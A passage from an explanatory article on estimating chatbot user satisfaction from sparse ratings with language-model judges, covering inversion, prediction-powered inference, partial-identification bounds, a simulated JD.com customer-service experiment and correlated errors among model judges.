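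If the frequencies are exact and exclusion holds, any nonzero J gives the correct answer. A model that rated 31% of good conversations and 30% of bad ones as good would be enough. A model with a J of −0.5 would also be enough, even though it is wrong more often than right, because the pattern of its errors is known.

The cost of a low J is imprecision. Any error in the numerator gets divided by J, so the standard error grows in proportion to 1/J and the variance in proportion to 1/J². Lee and colleagues give the variance as

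[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

Here p is the share of "good" scores among n conversations, θ is the true share of good conversations, q₁ is sensitivity, q₀ is specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of conversations that people rated good and bad. In the running example, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. If sensitivity were 0.5 instead of 0.8, J would be 0.2 and the standard error would be about 3.2 points. In both cases, more than 90% of the variance comes from the limited number of human ratings, so scoring more transcripts would hardly reduce the standard error.

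A low J also magnifies failures of the exclusion assumption. Suppose the model scores 35% of dissatisfied non-respondents' conversations as good, compared with 30% for dissatisfied respondents. With 25,500 such non-respondents, the difference adds 1,275 "good" scores and raises the overall share by about 1.3 points. Dividing by J turns this into an error of 2.6 points if J is 0.5, or 6.4 points if J is 0.2.

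A mismatch among satisfied non-respondents causes a larger error here, because there are 66,500 of them. If the model correctly classifies 5% fewer of them than it should, the estimate falls by almost 7 points when J is 0.5 and by about 17 when J is 0.2.

### Accuracy and the width of the interval

When the human rating has more levels than the model rating, the exclusion assumption usually gives an interval whose width is only loosely related to the model's accuracy. Chen and colleagues prove a minimum for how much the model ratings must narrow the worst-case interval. In the three-level example, the model gives a "good" score to 90% of people who hold the top opinion and 44% of non-respondents. The minimum for the upper end depends on this 46-point gap, which implies that at least 46% of non-respondents hold a lower opinion. The upper end must therefore fall by at least 0.38, and in this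 example it falls by 0.64.

A model that clearly separates the top opinion from the rest therefore guarantees a large gain. But a less accurate model can give a narrower interval. The model in the example scores 10%, 30% and 90% of the three groups' conversations as good, which gives an interval of 1.875 to 2.193 for the average. A second model that scored 30%, 40% and 60% as good would distinguish the groups much less well, but its interval would be 1.95 to 2.17. This interval is narrower because the second model's rates rise more evenly from one opinion to the next, which helps to identify an average.

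The weaker model is also more sensitive to violations of exclusion. Suppose each model scores conversations as good 6 percentage points more often for non-respondents with a middle opinion than for respondents with the same opinion. The first model's interval moves to 1.94–2.24 and still contains the true average of 2.1, but the second model's interval moves to 2.13–2.31 and misses it. Choosing the model with the narrowest interval could therefore mean choosing the one that depends most on exclusion holding exactly.

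### How much human labelling a judge can save

The company does not need the exclusion assumption if it has a validation sample, which is a random sample of conversations that all have human ratings. The human ratings alone then give an unbiased estimate, and the model can help only by making it more precise.

Prediction-powered inference has a tuned version for this purpose, which gives the model a weight λ:

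estimate = average human rating in the sample + λ × (average of F over all conversations − average of F in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the standard version and setting it to 0 ignores the model. The analyst chooses the value that minimises the variance, which is about 0.46 in the running example. With 1,000 randomly chosen human ratings and 100,000 model ratings, the methods compare as follows:

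| Method | Standard error | Random human ratings that would do as well on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 1.4 points | 1,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.5 points | about 910 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 1.3 points | about 1,300 |
| Inversion | 2.7 points | about 300 |

All four estimates centre on or very near 70%, so the model's errors no longer cause meaningful bias. The errors can still make an estimate less accurate than one that ignores the model. This happens with standard prediction-powered inference and, to a much greater degree, with inversion.

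Inversion is the least precise of these methods in a random sample because it uses the human ratings only to estimate the model's error rates. It ignores the share of those ratings that are good, which is the most direct evidence available in a random sample. That share is misleading among volunteers, which is why inversion was the only method that gave the right answer from volunteered ratings when exclusion held. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes-or-no ratings in large samples, the tuned version is the most precise of these methods and inversion is less precise than the standard version. In their simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, inversion's confidence intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the tuned version's.

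How much the tuned version saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the model rating and the human rating. With a very large number of model ratings,

variance = (1 − ρ²) × variance from the human ratings alone

In the running example ρ² is 0.23, so each human rating is worth 1/(1 − 0.23), or about 1.3, ratings without the model. The model that was right 90% of the time on a service with 5% bad conversations has a ρ² of only 0.25 despite its accuracy, because few conversations are bad and about two thirds of those it scores as bad are actually good.

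Dorner and colleagues prove a general limit for tests in which a judge model marks another model's answers. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it marks, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Their result for judges that give graded scores is slightly weaker.

An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge misjudges 10% of the answers. In the best case, the judge catches every wrong answer, so all its mistakes are false alarms. It then marks 20% of the answers as wrong, and half of those answers are correct. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answers' actual correctness is 0.44, so each human label is equivalent to 1.8 labels without the judge. If wrong answers become rarer and the judge's error rate falls with them, staying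 equal to their share, the figure approaches 2 but never reaches it.

The same arithmetic applies to satisfaction. If a better-than-chance model makes at least as many mistakes as there are dissatisfied users, it can at most double the value of a random sample of ratings. When a service has few unhappy users, it is therefore hard for any judge to add much to that sample.

The savings are smaller in practice. Dorner and colleagues ran experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. They found savings of more than a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

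Kim works out how many human reviews a study needs. Let n* be the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without a model, and N the number of conversations the model rates. Solving Kim's variance equation for the number of randomly chosen human ratings gives

n = n* × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n*/N)

If n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, a study with 2,000 model ratings needs 65 human ratings. More model ratings would reduce that number only slightly, because it can't fall below n* × (1 − ρ²), or 60. If n* is 100 and ρ² is 0.1, doubling the model ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed only from 95 to 92.

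Concentrating human ratings on the kinds of conversation that the model predicts badly also helps, but not much. In one of Kim's examples, the model has a ρ² of 0.8 for half of the 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The best allocation uses 33 human ratings from the first half and 61 from the second. This makes 94 in total, compared with about 101 for an even split. The largest saving Kim reports from this kind of allocation is 12.9%.

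The formula needs a value of ρ² in advance, usually from a pilot study. If the pilot overestimates ρ², the sample will be too small. The formula also requires a rating from everyone in the sample, which is easier to get from paid reviewers than from users.

### How well models predict users' own ratings

Model judges can appear accurate when they are compared with other readers. The judges in MT-Bench, for example, agreed with expert annotators 85% of the time. Users' ratings of their own conversations have been much harder to predict.

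Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, interviewed 21 computer science researchers while they used a research assistant that tailors its reports to the reader. Each participant brought five papers and three questions of their own. Over 90 minutes, they judged the assistant's description of their interests, its proposed actions and the resulting reports. They were satisfied with 73% of 1,044 items.

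The team then asked four language models to predict these judgements. It matched every output a participant disliked with two that the same person liked, one of them chosen for its similar style, so always answering "liked" would be right about two thirds of the time. The models had the same context as the participants, plus six examples and a definition of the quality in question, but none did significantly better than this baseline.

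The result is discouraging for anyone who wants to replace users with a model, but it is less conclusive for inversion. A model that recognised 65% of the liked outputs and 65% of the disliked ones would be right 65% of the time, which is below the baseline, but would still have a J of 0.3. Matching the outputs by style also made the test harder than it would have been with a random set. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that another prompt or a specially trained model might do better, although changing the number of examples made little difference.

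Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, found that it matters what one asks the model. Thirteen professional annotators held 223 conversations with systems that answered questions about Microsoft's cloud service, then rated their own satisfaction from 1 to 4. The judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old. When the team asked it directly how satisfied the user would be, its predictions were worse than giving every conversation the same score:

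| Prediction of user satisfaction | Typical error (root mean square) | Correlation with the user's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The same score for every conversation | 0.82 | none |
| Direct question, most likely answer | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| Direct question, average over possible answers | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Direct question, calibrated | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Nine questions, calibrated | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The last row adds eight narrower questions, on topics such as conciseness and citation quality. A small neural network, trained on 741 human ratings of simulated conversations, combined the model's answers and adjusted them to each annotator's habits.

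Hashemi and colleagues conclude from the drop in error from 0.82 to 0.42 that their method explains about three quarters of the variance in satisfaction. That is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the variance. The discrepancy may partly arise because the network learned how generous each annotator is, which lowers the error but does little to identify which conversations went well. Without the adjustment for individual annotators, the error rose to 0.60 and the correlation fell to 0.20.

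In a further test, the correlation rose to 0.72 when the network also received the annotators' own answers to the eight questions. This suggests that the narrower questions were sensible and that the model's answers to them were the weak point.

Individual habits matter just as much in Wang, Guo and colleagues' *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026). Its 90 users rated 6,474 chatbot responses from their own Chinese conversations about recipes, gifts, travel and learning new skills on a scale from 1 to 5. When judges using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were given no information about the user, their scores had a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.21 with these ratings.

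The team then gave the judge a summary of how the same user had rated conversations on other subjects, and adjusted its scores to that user's usual distribution. The correlation rose to 0.36, and on a subset of 20 users it reached 0.42 with the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. But copying the user's rating of a similar earlier response alone gave a correlation of 0.33, so most of the personalised judge's accuracy seems to have come from the user's past ratings.

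This is a serious limitation when ratings are missing, because users who never rate have no past ratings to learn from, and the company has only the generic judge for them. If a user has rated before, putting those ratings in the prompt can make the exclusion assumption harder to defend.

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Chen, Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict the votes for three pairs of models, each with 414 to 494 votes. The estimates of J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, though each relied on fewer than 50 votes. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the 90% confidence interval from the judge's raw scores almost never contained the true share of votes.

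The team also used a random tenth of the votes to correct the scores. Inversion produced nearly uninformative intervals, 76 to 96 points wide. Tuned prediction-powered inference produced intervals 27 to 30 points wide. The ordinary formula, applied to the same 41 to 49 votes without any judge, would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges don't appear to have saved any human labelling here.

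Kim's formula shows how much the correlations in these studies would reduce the number of human ratings needed. To match the precision of 200 random human ratings, a study using a judge with a correlation of 0.2 would need 192. A correlation of 0.35 would reduce the number to about 175, and 0.42 to about 165. The strongest models at the end of 2026 are far more capable than the judges in these studies and may well do better, but they would need a correlation above 0.7 to halve the number.

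### Unstable and bunched scores

Some of a model's inaccuracy comes from the way it produces scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models score responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each, using a setting that allows some randomness. Only 70–80% of the scores from even the most consistent models matched the most common score for the same response, compared with 40–50% from the least consistent.

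The scores also bunched near the top of the scale, which made ties common. On a ten-point scale, some models gave even the less preferred responses an average of 7 to 8. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and scored both responses the same in another 42.5%.

Random variation in the model's scores lowers J but doesn't violate the exclusion assumption, because a random draw inside the model is unrelated to the user's decision to rate. If a tenth of the scores in the running example flipped at random, sensitivity would fall from 80% to 74% and the share of bad conversations scored as good would rise from 30% to 34%, so J would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Averaging several runs removes much of this noise, but not the mistakes the model makes every time.

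The number of runs averaged has to be the same for every conversation. If a company averaged ten runs for conversations with a human rating and used a single run for the rest, the scores of non-respondents would be noisier than those of respondents with the same opinion, so the company's own procedure would violate the exclusion assumption.

Bunching doesn't violate exclusion, for a similar reason. If a fine-grained score is unrelated to response among users with the same opinion, merging some of its levels can't create a relation. Whether bunching loses information depends on which conversations end up with the same score. A model that gave every satisfied user's conversation an 8 and every dissatisfied user's a 7 would produce a badly inflated average, but inversion would recover the true share of satisfied users exactly. If it gave both groups an 8, its scores would carry no information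 about satisfaction.

Girrbach and colleagues propose a way to reduce both problems. The analyst averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of using the single score the model outputs. The result is the same on every run and rarely ties. In tests on pairs of responses, this method identified the preferred response at least as often as ordinary scoring for most models, with gains of up to 5 percentage points in average accuracy. To use such a score in the linear programs, an analyst has to divide it into a few levels, with the same cut-offs for respondents and non-respondents.

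## The customer-service experiment

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, who devised the linear programs for these intervals, tested them on 3,300 real customer-service conversations from JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer. Each conversation has a human rating, so the true average is known, but the researchers used language models to simulate the decision to leave a rating. Adding a model's ratings narrowed the interval for average satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 5, from an average width of 2.05 points to 0.23, a reduction of about 89%.

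### The conversations and their ratings

The human ratings come from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*. They kept only conversations in which a classifier detected negative emotion, and drew 300 from each of 11 types of transaction, such as deliveries and returns. They hired 40 annotators for this collection and four others. At least three annotators rated each conversation, and a fourth checked it if the first three all disagreed. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.574, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

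Y is therefore an outsider's estimate of the customer's satisfaction. The annotators' scale also mainly measures whether the customer got what they asked for. A 1 means the service neither understood nor fulfilled the request, and a 5 means it did both completely and efficiently. A customer who received a correct answer about a late parcel might still be angry that it was late. The annotators and the model read the same text, which probably makes the annotators' ratings easier to predict than customers' own.

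Chen, Liu and colleagues, who collected the original million or so conversations, say in *The JDDC Corpus* (2019) that the customers were talking to human service staff. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong describe the conversations as exchanges with automated systems, possibly because Sun and colleagues label the staff's side "system". The method works the same way in either case, but how readily customers give a rating may depend on whether they talked to a person or a chatbot.

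The ratings are heavily concentrated:

| Human rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2 | 144 | 725 | 2,287 | 142 |
| Share | 0.1% | 4.4% | 22.0% | 69.3% | 4.3% |

The average rating is 3.73. Fewer than 5% of the conversations have a rating below 3, even though every conversation in the experiment showed signs of negative emotion. This limits how much selective response can bias the average. If customers with a rating of 3 or less responded three times as often as everyone else, the respondents' average would be 3.42, only 0.31 points too low. The experiment also provides almost no evidence about very dissatisfied customers, because at most two conversations show how a model scores them.

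### How the simulated customers decided

For each conversation, the team drew a persona at random from about 2,000 summaries of real people, based on their answers to a long survey. A language model played that person and gave the probability that they would leave a rating. The team then kept the rating with that probability and otherwise hid it. GPT-5.4-mini, Grok-4-20-Reasoning and DeepSeek-V3.2 each simulated the responses separately.

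The exclusion assumption can fail in this design. The simulated customer may react to something that the annotators' rating doesn't capture, such as a rude reply. If the model rating reflects the same thing, it will be related to response even among conversations with the same human rating.

But it also excludes one of the main reasons to expect a failure with real users. In the earlier temperament example, hard-to-please users were both less satisfied and more likely to respond. Here, the persona took no part in the conversation and did not influence the annotators. Its temperament can affect R but not Y, so it can't create the collider that caused the problem in that example.

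### Twelve ways to ask for a rating

The team wrote twelve prompts by combining three perspectives with four questions. The model judged the conversation as the simulated customer, as a typical customer or as a neutral service auditor. Three questions asked for scores from 1 to 5, one each for the interaction overall, how far the customer's goal was achieved, and how well the service handled the request. The fourth asked for a yes or no on whether the issue was resolved, or at least far enough along for the customer to proceed. Only the prompts for the simulated customer included the persona.

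Three models ran each prompt. With three simulators of response, this makes 108 combinations of prompt, rating model and simulator.

For each prompt, the team measured relevance, defined as the rank correlation between F and Y, which was between 0.29 and 0.39. It also checked how closely the rating met the exclusion assumption by testing whether F and R were independent among conversations with the same human rating, and by measuring how much the probability of response differed between model ratings within each of these groups. The team could run these checks, which an ordinary platform could not, because it had hidden the missing ratings itself.

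| Prompts | Mean rank correlation with Y | Combinations that passed the exclusion test |
|---|---|---|
| *1–5 scores, by perspective* | | |
| Simulated customer | 0.36 | 48% |
| Typical customer | 0.35 | 74% |
| Service auditor | 0.31 | 85% |
| *By question* | | |
| Overall rating (1–5) | 0.35 | 56% |
| Goal achieved (1–5) | 0.34 | 78% |
| Request handled well (1–5) | 0.33 | 74% |
| Issue resolved (yes/no) | 0.31 | 93% |

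Across perspectives, the more closely a prompt's scores tracked the human ratings, the less often they passed the exclusion test. The simulated customer's scores did worst because the persona could affect both the score and whether the customer responded. A model told that the customer is easy-going and helpful may give a higher score, and the simulator may also make that customer more likely to respond. Including the persona in X might solve this problem, but the team's test held only the human rating fixed.

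Asking the model for an overall rating probably causes a milder version of the same problem, because the answer can depend on tone, patience and frustration, all of which could also affect whether the simulated customer responds. Asking whether the issue was resolved makes this less likely. Resolution surely affects response too, but mostly through the customer's satisfaction, and the exclusion assumption allows that.

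The yes/no questions had an average gap in response probability of 0.012 at a fixed human rating, compared with 0.037 for the five-level scores. This advantage may be partly due to having fewer levels. Five levels divide the conversations into smaller groups, whose response rates vary more by chance. Merging levels can also hide a real difference between them.

The test rejected exclusion in 27 of the 108 combinations. If exclusion held everywhere, a test at the usual 5% level would reject it in about five. The violations were small, however, with an average gap in response probability below 0.045 for every kind of prompt. The test also provides little evidence about unhappy customers, since more than two thirds of the conversations it compares have a rating of 4.

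### Narrow intervals from weak ratings

The midpoint of the interval missed the true average by 0.06 points on average, about 41% less than the classical methods, whose error was therefore around 0.10 points. Those methods included filling in missing ratings with a regression on F and using a version of the imputation assumption.

The true average need not be near the midpoint of the interval. In the team's simulation with six rating levels, it was almost at the lower end. The small error in this experiment is specific to these conversations and simulated customers, and another service could get a larger error from an equally narrow interval.

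The team compared prompts by measuring the distance from the true average to the farther end of the interval, so that both wide and misplaced intervals count as errors. The yes/no questions did best, with an average distance of 0.136 points. The auditor prompts did only slightly better than the simulated-customer prompts (0.172 against 0.189).

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong conclude that impersonal, factual prompts make the best weak shadow variables. The yes/no results support this, but the five-level scores for achieving the customer's goal do not. Those scores were among the better ones on the exclusion test but had the largest average distance of the four questions, 0.213. The overall ratings did worst on the exclusion test and came second in average distance, at 0.156. An analyst who chose a prompt only by its exclusion test result could therefore get a less useful interval.

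Correlation with the human ratings is no better a guide to interval width. Of the three models that rated the conversations, the one with the lowest correlation gave the narrowest intervals. This can happen because more than nine in ten of the conversations have a human rating of 3 or 4, so a model can get a high correlation just by separating those two groups. The ends of the interval depend heavily on how the model scores the rare conversations that people rated 2 or 5.

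Two invented yes/no models show how this can happen. The example assumes that half of the JD.com ratings at each level are missing, and it leaves out the two conversations rated 1.

| | "Yes" rates for human ratings 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Correlation with Y | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10%, 20%, 80%, 85% | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Second model | 35%, 50%, 65%, 80% | 0.19 | 0 |

The first model distinguishes 3s from 4s well, but barely distinguishes 2s from 3s or 4s from 5s. The non-respondents are a mix of 2s and 4s at the lower end of its interval and a mix of 3s and 5s at the upper end, and both mixes produce the observed share of "yes" scores. The second model makes many more mistakes, but its rate of "yes" scores rises in even steps, which identifies the average exactly. The real models didn't fit these patterns as neatly, but the same mechanism could make the least correlated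 model the most useful for estimating an average.

### What changed between versions

In the first version of the work, from February 2026, model ratings were reported to narrow the interval by 75–83%. The later figure of about 89% comes from a different experiment, so the increase isn't evidence that the method improved.

In the first version, GPT-4o-mini rated the same 3,300 conversations. The team tried a plain prompt, a prompt with five examples, a prompt asking the model to reason before scoring, and a version of the model trained on some of the human ratings. The team then generated 1,000 random patterns of response, choosing a response rate between 10% and 90% for each level of the human rating. Response depended only on the human rating, so the exclusion assumption held by construction.

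The model was a poor judge. Its scores differed from the annotators' by between 0.48 and 0.61 points on average, while giving every conversation a 4 would have produced an average difference of only 0.35. The intervals nevertheless contained the true average in at least 98% of the simulated patterns for every kind of prompt. With the prompt that asked the model to reason first, the average errors were:

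| Estimate of average satisfaction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Midpoint of the interval with model ratings | 0.03 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.09 |
| Imputation | 0.09 |
| Respondents' average | 0.11 |
| Midpoint of the interval without model ratings | 0.14 |
| Raw model average | 0.30 |
| Heckman's selection model | 0.96 |

Heckman's (1979) method did badly because it needs an instrument, and the only variable available was the model's rating. The other comparisons also favoured the intervals, because the simulation satisfied their assumption but violated those of the other methods. The simulation tested the estimator well, but it couldn't show whether exclusion is realistic.

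The revision tested this more seriously by letting simulated people decide whether to respond. It also started from a wider interval, 2.05 points without model ratings compared with 1.46 in February. An interval of 0.23 would be 84% narrower than the February baseline, so much of the apparent gain could come from the change of baseline.

### From simulated customers to real ones

No real customer decided whether to leave a rating in either version. The evidence that exclusion nearly holds therefore shows how language models behave when they play survey respondents. Part of the team's answer to this concern is that the results were similar across all nine pairings of a rating model with a response simulator, so they are unlikely to depend on the quirks of a single model. But different language models can misrepresent why people leave ratings in the same way, and all nine pairings would then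 give similar results that don't hold for real customers.

The simulated customers also left ratings far more often than most real users do. A worst-case interval 2.05 points wide on a five-point scale implies that about half of them left a rating. The rate could be nearer a third, because the data contained almost no 1s and the linear programs may therefore have been limited to ratings of 2 and above. Reported rates for deployed chatbots are under 5%.

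At a 5% response rate, 3,300 conversations would produce about 165 ratings. If customers responded equally often whatever their rating, about seven of these would be 2s, seven would be 5s, and probably none would be 1s. The model's error pattern at both ends of the scale would then have to be estimated from a handful of conversations. A large platform could make up for this with more conversations, but the experiment doesn't show how well the estimator would perform.

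The same gap in response probability can also be a more serious violation of exclusion when response rates are low. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong's sensitivity analysis for such violations uses ρ to limit differences in the odds of non-response rather than in its probability. When about half of users respond, a gap of 0.045 in probability is a modest difference of about 0.18 in log-odds. Near a 5% response rate, the same gap could mean that 2.75% of one group respond and 7.25% of another, a difference of about 1.0 in log-odds.

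If the two groups are similar in size, each differs from their overall level by about half the gap, so ρ would have to be about 0.09 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. In the running example, the interval was about six times as wide when ρ was 0.5 as when it was 0.1.

The gap in probability might well shrink as response rates fall. If the log-odds gap stayed at 0.18, the probability gap at a 5% response rate would be less than one percentage point, and exclusion would be about as good an approximation as it was in the experiment. But the experiment covers only high response rates, so it can't show whether the log-odds gap or the probability gap would stay the same, and an operator who takes a value of ρ from these simulations has to assume which one does.

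Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong also stress that they claim only bounds on the average, not a single estimate. Bounds have an advantage over a single estimate because they show how much remains unknown even if exclusion holds. They don't protect against a failure of exclusion, though, and when the interval is narrow, a small error can make it miss the true average. An interval 0.23 points wide extends only 0.115 points either side of its midpoint, so an error of 0.12 in its position would make it miss the true average even if that average would otherwise have been at the midpoint.

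## What model ratings cannot supply

Unlike the researchers in the JD.com experiment, most companies can't check their estimates against a full set of human ratings, and some have no human ratings at all. They may also want to know more than the average rating for one system, such as which customers are unhappy or whether a new chatbot is better than the old one.

### No human ratings at all

Suppose the service in the running example had never collected a rating and knew only that the model scores 65% of its conversations as good. The data can't rule out that the model's scores are unrelated to users' opinions, in which case the share of satisfied users could be anything from 0 to 100%. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that this is true however many models and prompts the company uses. Assuming that satisfied users' conversations get "good"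 scores at least as often as dissatisfied users' doesn't help, because that still allows the two rates to be equal.

The exclusion assumption doesn't help either when R is 0 for every user. F is then automatically independent of R, so the assumption holds. But it works by extending the error pattern from respondents to non-respondents, and here there are no respondents.

### Three models instead of a human

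Dawid and Skene (1979) studied how to estimate raters' error rates when nobody knows the right answers, which seems to offer a way around the missing human judgements. As Dell and Rambachan explain, three raters are enough for a yes-or-no question if their errors are independent among cases with the same true answer. There are seven unknowns: the share of good conversations (θ) and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Three yes-or-no scores have eight possible combinations, whose frequencies add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. Two raters would provide only three for five unknowns.

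The method works by interpreting agreement. If errors are independent, two models' scores can be related only because both depend on the truth:

covariance of two models' scores = θ × (1 − θ) × J₁ × J₂

Three models give three such equations, and how often all three models agree provides the extra information needed to separate θ from the values of J. Each model must also be better than chance. Otherwise, swapping the labels "good" and "bad" would produce a second solution.

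In the earlier service, 5% of conversations are bad, and a model correctly rates 90% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. With three such models and independent errors, the method returns 5% without any human ratings. If the second and third models instead copy the first model's score in a random 40% of conversations, each model is still right 90% of the time, but the method treats the extra agreement as accuracy. It estimates that 9.3% of conversations are bad and that each model is right 94% of the time. These estimates fit the frequencies of all eight combinations of scores exactly, so the error can't be detected from the scores alone.

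Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong option rather than from similarities between the models, but either cause violates the assumption that errors are independent.

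Satisfaction ratings differ from exam questions. On a yes-or-no rating, two models that are both wrong always agree, so what matters is how often they are wrong about the same case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. On one set of 400 pairs, each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

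Adding more models has little effect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the truth. A standard formula converts the average correlation between errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of models / (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

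Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong together. Kohli also tried Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy, but neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent voters would achieve. Human annotators also disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

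A model in a panel can give the right answer without anyone being able to tell which answer is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions received a correct answer from at least one of 15 models. The models' majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Answers from different prompts to the same model are also not independent. Dell and Rambachan tested pairs of prompts on congressional bills and on speeches about immigration, using human labels as the truth. They measured how far each pair's joint answers were from what independence would imply. The distance was 3 to 6 times the threshold for rejecting independence on the bills and 8 to 20 times on the speeches. These ratios are strong evidence of dependence, but they don't measure its size, because the same dependence would produce a higher ratio with more documents.

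Raters are independent if two models' scores are unrelated among users with the same opinion. Exclusion requires instead that, among those users, a model's score is unrelated to whether the user responds. Three prompts that always give identical scores are completely dependent, but each can satisfy exclusion, and inversion then works with any of them. Three models could also make independent errors while one of them violates exclusion because its transcripts include the automatic message thanking users for a rating. Correlated errors are therefore a reason to use respondents' ratings rather than to reject the methods that rely on them.

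### Borrowing accuracy figures from elsewhere

A company without ratings of its own may still know how well a model performed somewhere else. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show what it can conclude from minimum values for sensitivity and specificity, without assuming anything about how different models' errors are related:

lowest share of good = (share of "good" scores + minimum specificity − 1) / minimum specificity

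highest share of good = share of "good" scores / minimum sensitivity

(A result below 0 is set to 0, and a result above 1 is set to 1.) Suppose outside evidence shows that the model in the running example recognises at least 80% of satisfied users and at least 70% of dissatisfied ones. Since 65% of conversations have a "good" score, at most 0.65/0.80, or 81%, of users can be satisfied. Since 35% have a "bad" score, at most 0.35/0.70, or 50%, can be dissatisfied. The satisfied share is therefore between 50% and 81%. Inversion gives a single estimate of 70% because it treats these two rates as exact values rather than minimums.

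Chen, Rambachan and Tamer apply the formulas to 1,000 chatbot responses, 65% of which experts had judged toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses, with a sensitivity of 79.5% and a specificity of 87.1%, which puts the toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%. Allowing for sampling error in the accuracy figures widens the range to 46.8–74.4%. Adding GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 didn't narrow the range, because GPT-4's limits were tighter at both ends. Knowing only how many models flagged each response, and not which ones, would have given a range of 34.8–73.1%.

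All three models date from 2023, and newer ones should give tighter bounds. More importantly, the accuracy figures come from the same 1,000 responses, so the example doesn't test whether figures from one setting hold in another. Dell and Rambachan note that existing benchmarks mostly test models on tasks such as exams and coding, and usually report overall accuracy, which isn't enough to correct an estimate. They suggest reporting how far performance could fall before a conclusion no longer holds. In the running example, the claim that most users are satisfied holds only if specificity is above 70%, so it fails if the model is even slightly worse at recognising dissatisfied users than the outside evidence suggests.

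### Users who never leave a rating

A service can have thousands of ratings and still have none from one kind of user. Suppose that in the first three-level example, where the true average is 2.1, the 20% of users who would give a 1 leave without rating, while the others respond as before. The platform receives 5,000 ratings of 2 and 6,000 ratings of 3, and the model scores 37,100 of the 89,000 unrated conversations as good.

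If the analyst assumes that nobody would have given a 1, there are two equations for two unknowns. Solving them gives 71,667 non-respondents who would have given a 2 and 17,333 who would have given a 3, which makes the average 2.23. The result looks exact, and both numbers are plausible, but it leaves out 20,000 very unhappy users.

An analyst who allows for such users has no evidence about how the model scores their conversations. The model might score 41.7% of them as good, its rate for all unrated conversations, so every non-respondent could be one of these users. The lowest possible average is then 1.17, the same as without the model. The model's ratings still lower the highest possible average from 2.95 to 2.23, because many 3s from non-respondents would have produced more "good" scores.

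A mild assumption narrows the range of possible averages. If the model rates the unhappiest users' conversations as good no more often than those of users who would give a 2, the average lies between 1.52 and 2.23. To narrow the range further, the company needs ratings from the missing group. A simple random sample includes few members of a rare group, and Dell and Rambachan discuss ways to oversample cases that are hard for a model or that resemble what the researcher is looking for. Every conversation must still have a known, nonzero chance of selection, because sampling only those with angry words, for example, would miss users who leave quietly.

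### Averages and individual users

Knowing the average doesn't reveal the individual missing ratings. In the running example, if exclusion holds, inversion gives the correct average, 70%. But if a company apologised to the user in each of the 31,150 unrated conversations that the model scored as bad, 13,300 of the apologies, or 43%, would go to satisfied users. Guessing each missing rating from the model's score is right for 77% of non-respondents, only slightly better than the 72% from guessing that everyone was satisfied.

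With more rating levels, the data may not even determine the share of users who were unhappy. In the second three-level example, the data identified only the average.

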